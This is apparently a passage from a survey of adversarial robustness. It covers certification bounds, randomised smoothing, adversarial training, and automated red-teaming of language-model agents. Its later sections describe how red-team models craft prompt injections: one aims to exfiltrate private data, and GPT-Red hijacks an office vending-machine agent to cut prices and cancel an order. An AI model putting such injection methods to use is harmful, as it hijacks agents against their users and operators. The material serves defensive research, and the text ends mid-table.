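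Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if some classifier resists nearly all changes of length $\epsilon$, then nearly all the images in at least one class must lie in a region whose volume shrinks in proportion to $e^{-n\epsilon}$ as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. Small regions alone don't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might share one. But if the regions are also at least $2\epsilon$ apart, with little overlap, a robust classifier exists. The proof gives no general method for finding it.

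Measurements of real data suggest that concentration leaves plenty of room for more robust classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates the limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. If each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, concentration alone would still permit robust accuracy above 93%, far more than any classifier had reached. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar calculation for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and was, on average, 6.59 away from an image. For an ordinary network with a comparable error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. Both calculations use hypothetical sets of errors, and a classifier that makes its errors in those places may be hard to learn.

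In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to several sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the pictures the same. They first estimated how much space each class takes up. As resolution increased, classes became so compact that the cube theorem gave meaningless negative probabilities. The estimate is rough because they had too few photographs and added altered copies to each class.

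Attacks nevertheless became easier by one measure as images grew. The researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled the most robust of 16 models on 90% of images. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, it fell about sixfold for food photographs and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures that the models had to trace to the program that made them. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total length of the change still grew, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7. Shafahi and colleagues had proved that if enlarging an image merely repeats its pixels, this length should grow in proportion to the image's width, here about sixfold. The added detail in larger images, or the way networks use it, seems to make them more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to the data and how much to the networks' design.

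A network's design probably affects its vulnerability to some extent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial inputs even when their weights are random. The proof does not extend to trained networks, because training changes the weights.

### The price in data and parameters

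A robust classifier may exist but require many training examples to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust accuracy in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their main model, each example has $d$ coordinates, and the two classes are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ is about 1 in size, but the noise in each coordinate is much larger, on the order of $d^{1/4}$.

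One labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. A linear classifier can simply use the example's values as its weights, because the noise mostly cancels when it adds up the $d$ products. But an attacker who may move every value by up to $\epsilon$ can make the pushes add up, as with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier. With weights of size $d^{1/4}$, the total is about $\epsilon d \times d^{1/4}$. The classifier's margin is only about $d$, so the attack succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds roughly $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the classifier holds out again when

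$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The number of examples needed grows with the square of the permitted change and the square root of the number of values in the input, so an image with four times as many pixels needs about twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer examples than this, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, any learning method does hardly better than guessing under attack.

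How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either $+1$ or $-1$, and a classifier that rounds each value before using it removes small changes, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, which may be why researchers made early progress on them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks withstood them on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. A shortage of training data would explain this gap, though other explanations are possible.

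Robustness may also require larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, describe smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, a small change to the input cannot move the output far. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ values each, whose labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with $p$ parameters. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is below the noise level by an amount $\eta$, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

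$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $nd$ is the total number of values in the training data. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. The chance that this function matches $n$ random labels is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters amounts to roughly $e^{p}$ different functions, so for any of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$. Equivalently, $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is the square root in the law.

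For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimate highly speculative because they had to guess how many dimensions the photographs vary in. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs and obtained a weaker bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$. Under that bound, about as many parameters as photographs might be enough.

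Wu and colleagues also proved that, for models of any size, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of $n^{1/d}$. This limit hardly constrains models in practice, because with $n$ = 14 million examples and $d$ = 150,528 values, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.0001.

All these bounds are minimums, so a model can meet them and still be fragile. They also concern the fit to training data, whereas an attacker cares about new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a smooth model fits noisy labels too closely, its error under attack is larger on new data than on its training data.

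### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a way of certifying decisions that works for networks of any design, because it only needs to see their answers. Cohen and colleagues presented it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every copy.
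2. Have an ordinary classifier label the copies, and take the most common label as the decision.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautiously low estimate $p_A$ of how often that label comes up, and a cautiously high estimate $p_B$ for the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The decision stays the same under any change to the input whose Euclidean length is below $R$. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values. Because $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

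The method works because an attacker who moves the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, which limits how much the labels can change. The worst case is a classifier with flat boundaries at right angles to the attacker's move. Then $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$, and the two are equal when $r = R$.

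Flat boundaries also appear in theorems that limit robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, under bell-curve noise, a region with a flat boundary gains the least probability when it expands, of all regions with equal probability. This limits how far an input can be from the nearest error if the classifier often fails on noisy copies of that input. Smoothing uses the same geometry to guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest error when the classifier rarely fails on noisy copies.

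Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that the classifier gives the leading label to 99% of the noisy copies and the runner-up to 1%. The radius is

$$0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$$

The certified radius would cover changing one value from black to white. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value can move by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps of an ordinary image. The usual test for image classifiers lets every value move by 8/255, which allows changes of length 12, more than ten times the certified radius.

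More sampling helps only a little. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, a tester can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9. Stronger noise increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Most recent systems therefore clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, do this very well.

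Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the decision is correct and certified out to a given radius. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 by adding a diffusion model to an existing classifier. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about a third of a grey level. On the much smaller MNIST images, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised the best result at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% by training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, which become serious at larger radii.

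Certificates can also measure an attack by the sum of its absolute changes instead of their Euclidean length. With this measure, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86% at a radius of 0.5 and 81% at a radius of 3, compared with 70% and 29% for the best earlier method. These are large gains, but the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is. A radius of 3 is also still small, equivalent to changing three of an image's 3,072 values from minimum to maximum.

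Some researchers settle for a weaker property called probabilistic robustness, the chance that a decision stays the same after a random change to the input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that training against attacks usually improved probabilistic robustness as well as resistance to attacks, while training on random changes did less to improve resistance to attacks.

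A certificate's guarantee ends at the edge of the certified set, and a rotated or cropped photograph usually lies far outside it.

### When a change alters the right answer

Larger radii are not always better, because a large enough change to an image also changes its correct label. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to half the brightness range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier whose decision never changes within that limit must therefore give every image the same label as the grey one.

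Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within limits that researchers were using to test robustness. Some of the classifiers had been proven not to change their decisions within those limits. The proofs were valid, so these classifiers kept giving the original answers, which were now wrong. Defences against small changes made this kind of error more common.

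Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial input, which give different results for a redrawn digit. For example, an attacker might change a 3 until people see an 8.

| The new image counts as adversarial if the model's answer differs from | Model answers 3 | Model answers 8 |
|---|---|---|
| its answer to the original image | No | Yes |
| the correct answer to the original image | No | Yes |
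| the correct answer to the new image | Yes | No |

The mistake counts as an error only under the last definition. The three definitions nearly always agree when changes are tiny and the classifier is accurate, so most research can ignore the difference. Hendrycks and Mazeika's goal allows large budgets and visible changes, so it needs the last definition, which requires somebody to supply the correct answer for every image an attacker might create.

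A norm (a measure of distance such as Euclidean length) cannot supply that answer, but in some cases the task itself can. For example, an analyst can run a modified program in isolation to find out whether it still steals passwords. For photographs and text, the standard is usually what people would say after a careful look. Those judgments are expensive to collect, and people sometimes disagree. A model trained to predict them would be one more proxy for an attacker to fool.

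Certificates are limited because a proof needs an exact description of the permitted inputs and of the correct answer for each. The inputs might be every image in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.01, for example, and the correct answer might be defined by a rule that a program can check. Nobody has an exact description of every image that people would recognise as a stop sign, so nobody can prove that a classifier is right about all of them.

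### The argument from human perception

A common reply to the impossibility theorems, which Pal and colleagues mention, is that robust classification must be possible because people recognise objects in photographs despite small changes. Several experiments have tested whether human recognition is as stable as this reply assumes.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built adversarial images to fool several networks at once and showed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers' answers shifted towards the wrong class. People with so little time may rely on a first impression that they would normally correct, so the result is weak evidence about unhurried judgement.

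*Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) gave people longer to look. In a typical trial, volunteers saw two altered copies of one photograph, such as a picture of a vase. A network classified one copy as a cat and the other as a truck, and the volunteers had to say which looked more like a cat. They chose the copy classified as a cat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps out of 255. The volunteers still saw a vase, and the alterations only slightly biased their forced choice.

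Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, found that image changes designed on ordinary networks hardly affected what people reported seeing. Changes of the same size designed on networks trained to resist attacks often made people report a different object, sometimes one the researchers had chosen in advance. People had seemed resistant to changes of this size because earlier attacks used a poor model of human vision.

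Researchers built all these attacks on artificial networks and then tried them on people. They cannot compute the gradient of a brain or test a million variants on one volunteer. They have therefore tested human vision only with black-box attacks and few attempts, and no one knows how well it would withstand the white-box attacks routinely used on networks.

The last experiment also raises a problem with using human judgement as the standard. If most people see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, a network that answers "bird" is correct by that standard, but both the people and the network are wrong if the task is to say what was in front of the camera.

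Human vision can ignore changes that fool ordinary neural networks, which is good evidence against the idea that high dimensions make such failures unavoidable. People are much weaker evidence that a system can make reliable decisions against well-resourced adversaries, because even careful people fall for forged documents, impersonated colleagues and adversaries who spend months gaining their trust.

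## Training models against attacks

Proofs cover only small, precisely defined changes, so developers who want a more robust model mostly use adversarial training. They attack the model while it is still learning and train it to decide correctly anyway. Image researchers have studied this defence more than any other, and OpenAI now trains its main language models in a similar way.

### The min-max problem

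Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

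Here $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The attacker controls the inner maximum and the developer controls the outer minimum. A model that brought the whole expression close to zero would resist nearly every attack within $S$, including attacks nobody had tried.

In practice, a search approximates the inner maximum. One round of training has four steps:

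1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the permitted limit.
2. Calculate how each pixel value affects the loss, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises it. If a value has gone past the limit, pull it back.
3. Repeat the second step several times.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The next round uses new attacks built against the updated model. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 and searched for each attack in seven steps of 2/255. Each update therefore took eight gradient calculations instead of one.

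A theorem from optimisation justifies the last step. If the search has found the worst input, changing the weights to lower the loss on that input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and the search only approximates the worst input, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The method also depends on the search finding inputs with high enough loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network trained to resist this search would resist any attack that relies only on gradients, though they could not rule out that a few much worse inputs exist that such searches rarely find.

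Networks trained against a weak, one-step attack with a large perturbation limit learned to handle only the narrow set of inputs that the attack produces, and had no robustness against the stronger multi-step search. Training against the multi-step search made some small networks assign every image the same label.

Their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was 89% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, but it dropped sharply when the changes went slightly beyond the limit used in training.

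### Nine years of progress on images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The 98 models tested under that limit average 53%.

The leaderboard's leading model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. The technique raised the model's accuracy under a 50-step attack from 76.4% to 78.2%. Under the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, its accuracy was 75.3%.

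An accuracy of three quarters is a large improvement on 2017, but the best model still fails on a quarter of the images under changes that people barely notice. Prescott and colleagues estimate that concentration alone would permit 93%, well above what the best model achieves.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leading one classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. The robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the gap is 17.5 points.

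The limit set on an attacker's changes also affects which model looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the maximum Euclidean length of the change, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. A model that ranks first at one limit may therefore be mediocre against an attacker who can make larger changes.

### Training an attacker alongside its targets

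Gradient searches work poorly on text, so developers of language models need another way to find the worst input. Some trained their models on templates or collections of known attacks, and adaptive attackers later broke three such defences almost completely. *GPT-Red* describes a language model that searches for attacks and learns along with the models it attacks. Both sides learn through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward.

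OpenAI starts from tasks that it already uses to train its models' ordinary abilities, such as answering a question from company files or repairing a program. One round of training for prompt injection works like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender model and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email. It also picks a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
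2. The attacker sees limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid.
5. The program plants a valid attack in the email, and the defender carries on with its task.
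6. Both models receive their rewards and the program updates their weights.

The attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, since otherwise it could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. For jailbreaks, the rewards depend on a scoring guide that rates how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. A higher rating raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's.

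The validity check stops the attacker from earning rewards by cheating. Programs and language models check that each attack stays in its assigned place and obeys any rules on format and length, and an invalid attack earns no reward. An outsider may control the text of a web page but not the search tool that fetched it, so an attack that rewrote the tool's output format would teach the defender little about real threats. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

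#### Why one defender is not enough

In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. A trick that beats the only defender keeps earning rewards, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another. OpenAI's researchers therefore used many defenders, including models that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick works well on all of them, so the attacker has to find the current defender's weaknesses.

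To see whether this happened, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. These attacks did not always succeed, because the attacker had learned to tailor them to its opponent. Letting the defenders keep learning also helped. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but worse at beating unfamiliar ones, and its attacks were more repetitive.

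#### Learning from failed attempts

The researchers compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that used the same number of queries to make attempts in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead tended to grow with the number of queries. Neither attacker had special training, so the advantage came from the feedback alone.

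In another test, GPT-Red had to extract a secret four-digit number and learned to narrow down the possibilities. If each answer rules out half of the remaining numbers, 14 answers are enough, whereas guessing takes about 5,000 attempts on average.

OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. A likely reason is that, in smaller experiments, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning improved faster and became more robust to unfamiliar attacks than defenders trained against a fixed one.

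GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a system outside its training. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and all agentic coding out of the training. The results are from July 2026.

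| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89% on some sets |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from Gray Swan's competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same competition, replayed | None succeeded |
| Attacks disguised as the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

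The first result is the most informative about new situations, because training on weak attacks gave the model considerable protection against stronger ones and in a kind of work it had not trained on. But on the hardest sets, nearly half of the attacks may still succeed. The true figures could be somewhat better, because labelling and scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests.

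The figure of under 4% comes from a search in which GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, and an attacker using different methods might do better. The test was harsher than real use in one way, because it left out the other protections that OpenAI builds around its models. A success rate of 4% per attempt would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 17 attempts, if the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally vulnerable.

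The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence, because people wrote those attacks for older models. The comparison with GPT-5.1 is striking but doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red.

OpenAI's researchers consider robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks, so the results for prompt injection in text provide little evidence about those. The researchers also acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

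Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, agrees that training by the leading developers seems to make these attacks much harder. In June, he commented on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attempts is below 0.05%. Willison was concerned about an attacker with a more sophisticated method, and the 6,000 failures don't guarantee that such an attacker would fail. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

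### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the assumption that an automated red-teamer which finds more attacks will produce a more robust model. It compared two existing red-teamers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models that learn to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning.

Each red-teamer attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of them and produced 4,282 successful attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69% and produced 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen on each red-teamer's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen: a fixed set of texts and two searches that could make about 250 attempts at each task.

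The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest attack success rate was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. They also tested a third red-teamer, PIPETTE-Red, which they designed to look for new strategies.

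| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

*Highest success rate of the three unseen attacks after training. Lower is better.*

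These percentages come from only 40 tasks, so each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. The largest difference between RL-Hammer and PISmith is 19 tasks against 11. In the other three comparisons, they differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance, and in one of these PISmith's larger collection gave the better defence. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't always help, but much weaker evidence that it usually hurts.

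The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen model. The rates are therefore useful for comparing defences but not for estimating how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary task.

#### Measuring the variety of attacks

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had mostly applied a few strategies to more tasks. A strategy here is a way of getting an agent to drop the user's instructions, such as pretending that the task is already complete. Both older red-teamers had incentives to vary their wording, but they could satisfy these by changing capitalization, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text, without finding a new strategy.

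The researchers therefore built a measure of strategy. A language model first describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers in which similar meanings have similar values. An algorithm then looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to rebuild all the descriptions, by minimising

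$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{i,j} |\Gamma_{ij}|$$

where the columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ holds the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term is large if the strategies rebuild the descriptions badly. The second pushes most of the amounts to zero, so that each description uses only a few strategies, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

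To score a new attack, the method finds the known strategies closest to it, and a language model grades how fully they explain how the attack works. The grade $E$ is between 0 and 1, close to 1 for a known strategy in new words and close to 0 for an unfamiliar one.

He and colleagues then scored how well each red-teamer's strategies explained a family of attacks from elsewhere. The average score should have risen as the red-teamer collected more attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stalled or drifted down after the first rounds, although PISmith kept finding attacks that worked.

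#### Paying the attacker for new strategies

When an attack succeeds, PIPETTE-Red earns the usual reward plus a novelty reward of $1-E$. A failed attack earns no novelty reward, so the red-teamer gains nothing by writing strange nonsense. Every 25 training steps, the algorithm rebuilds its list of strategies and keeps the old ones, so the red-teamer can't earn the novelty reward again by returning to an earlier trick. Its strategies eventually scored about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama against the outside family of attacks.

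Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE-Red also produced the largest collections of attacks (8,299 on Qwen), so these results alone don't show whether the variety or the number of attacks made the difference. No one has checked the grading model's scores against human judgement. He and colleagues also do not claim that lack of variety was the only reason for PISmith's poor results.

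Other research supports their explanation. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, cites an experiment in which researchers added attacks built mostly on two templates to a model's training. Attacks from an unfamiliar family then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. *AutoPI* also cites a cleaner test, on jailbreaks, that kept the number of training examples fixed and changed only the variety of techniques they covered. Robustness to unseen attacks improved as the variety increased. Google DeepMind has drawn a similar lesson and rewards its red-teaming model for different methods of manipulation instead of new wordings.

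#### Keeping the agent useful

An agent that encounters a prompt injection still has to read the surrounding material to finish its task. He et al. found that adversarial training can damage this ability. After imitation learning to resist RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it gave only one reward for a whole task. An agent that ignored the injection but stopped too early scored zero, the same as an agent the attacker had hijacked, so the reward did not distinguish between the two mistakes.

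Their full training method therefore gives feedback on each word, or piece of a word, that the agent writes. The developer knows where the planted instructions are, and can measure how likely the model would be to write the same piece if told to ignore them and if told to obey them. The feedback is based on

$$r = \log\frac{P(\text{piece} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{piece} \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

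which is positive for words that belong to the user's task and negative for words that serve the attacker. The agent also learns to check whether new material contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen completed 65% of ordinary tasks and Llama 41%, slightly more than before any adversarial training.

The method also worked against the two searches on larger models. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the stronger search succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before training and 10% afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%. However, the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and its standard instructions did not explain how PIPETTE works. The test therefore did not include an attack designed to defeat this defence, and He and colleagues expect that a search with a larger budget might succeed more often.

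### What training covers

Adversarial training teaches a model to handle the attacks that the training search tends to produce, and sufficiently similar ones. For images, researchers can define the permitted changes exactly, and a good search covers them fairly well. A search over text tends towards attacks like those that have already earned rewards, so it may almost never produce some strategies that a human attacker would try.

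Collecting more attacks does little to capture rare strategies. Suppose a strategy makes up one in 100,000 of the attacks a red-teamer produces. A collection of 4,282 attacks has a 4% chance of including it, and a collection of 7,132 has a 7% chance. If a reward for novelty raises the strategy's share to one in 1,000, the smaller collection will include it about 99% of the time. One example may not teach a model much, but a model can learn nothing directly from a strategy missing from the collection, and an attacker is free to choose that strategy.

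GPT-5.6's results on coding tasks show that some protection carries over to unfamiliar settings, but developers cannot count on this. *AutoPI* mentions a model that was being trained to recognise injections in the output of its tools. The training made it safer against those injections, but early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The developers could discover this only by testing both kinds of attack.

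## Whether larger models and longer reasoning bring robustness

Adversarial training adds robustness deliberately, but many researchers have hoped that models would also become more robust as they became more capable, because a system that understands its task well enough should stop falling for tricks. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) disputes this, arguing that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance, which would leave even very powerful AI systems open to exploitation.

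The essay's best evidence comes from the game of Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary that beat the superhuman program KataGo in 97% of their games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They chose Go because they expected programs trained to withstand an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit. The essay also gives an example in which robust image classifiers lag ordinary ones by about four years. One of the leading certified defences for photographs in 2022 labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly, which ordinary classifiers had managed in 2018.

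The essay concedes that capability often helps. For example, general pre-training makes image classifiers more robust, and some failures look like incompetence that may disappear in better systems. The essay gives a 20% chance that adversarial robustness is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. "Solved" here means only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

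Both positions can be partly right. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust accuracy has improved greatly since 2017 but remains far below the best accuracy on unaltered images.

### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of model size. The researchers turned two families of open language models into classifiers, so that every answer was clearly right or wrong, and compared sizes from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The main attack used gradients to choose a short string of text to add to the input.

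Without adversarial training, whether larger models were more robust depended on the task. When the models judged whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models judged which of two words was longer. In a separate test on chatbots, larger models resisted jailbreaks better, but Howe and colleagues think this is because of the safety training those chatbots had received.

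Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round required more.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, went back to these data with an analysis plan registered in advance. For eight models trained to recognise spam, he calculated how much computation it took to bring the attack success rate down to 10% without harming ordinary accuracy. For a model with $N$ parameters, the cost grew roughly as

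$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest of these models had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, and needed about 33 times as much computation for its defence. Pre-training costs grew in proportion to $N$, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of the pre-training computation to 0.03%.

This supports the view that scale helps, but Canale used the same kind of attack for training and testing, and tested every model at the same attack strength. Howe and colleagues had also tried moving the attack. When models trained against strings at the end of the text were tested with strings inserted nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

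### What size costs a jailbreaker

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests. It compared versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Attack | Rise in the attacker's computation | Success in ten steps, smaller model | Success in ten steps, larger model |
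|---|---|---|---|
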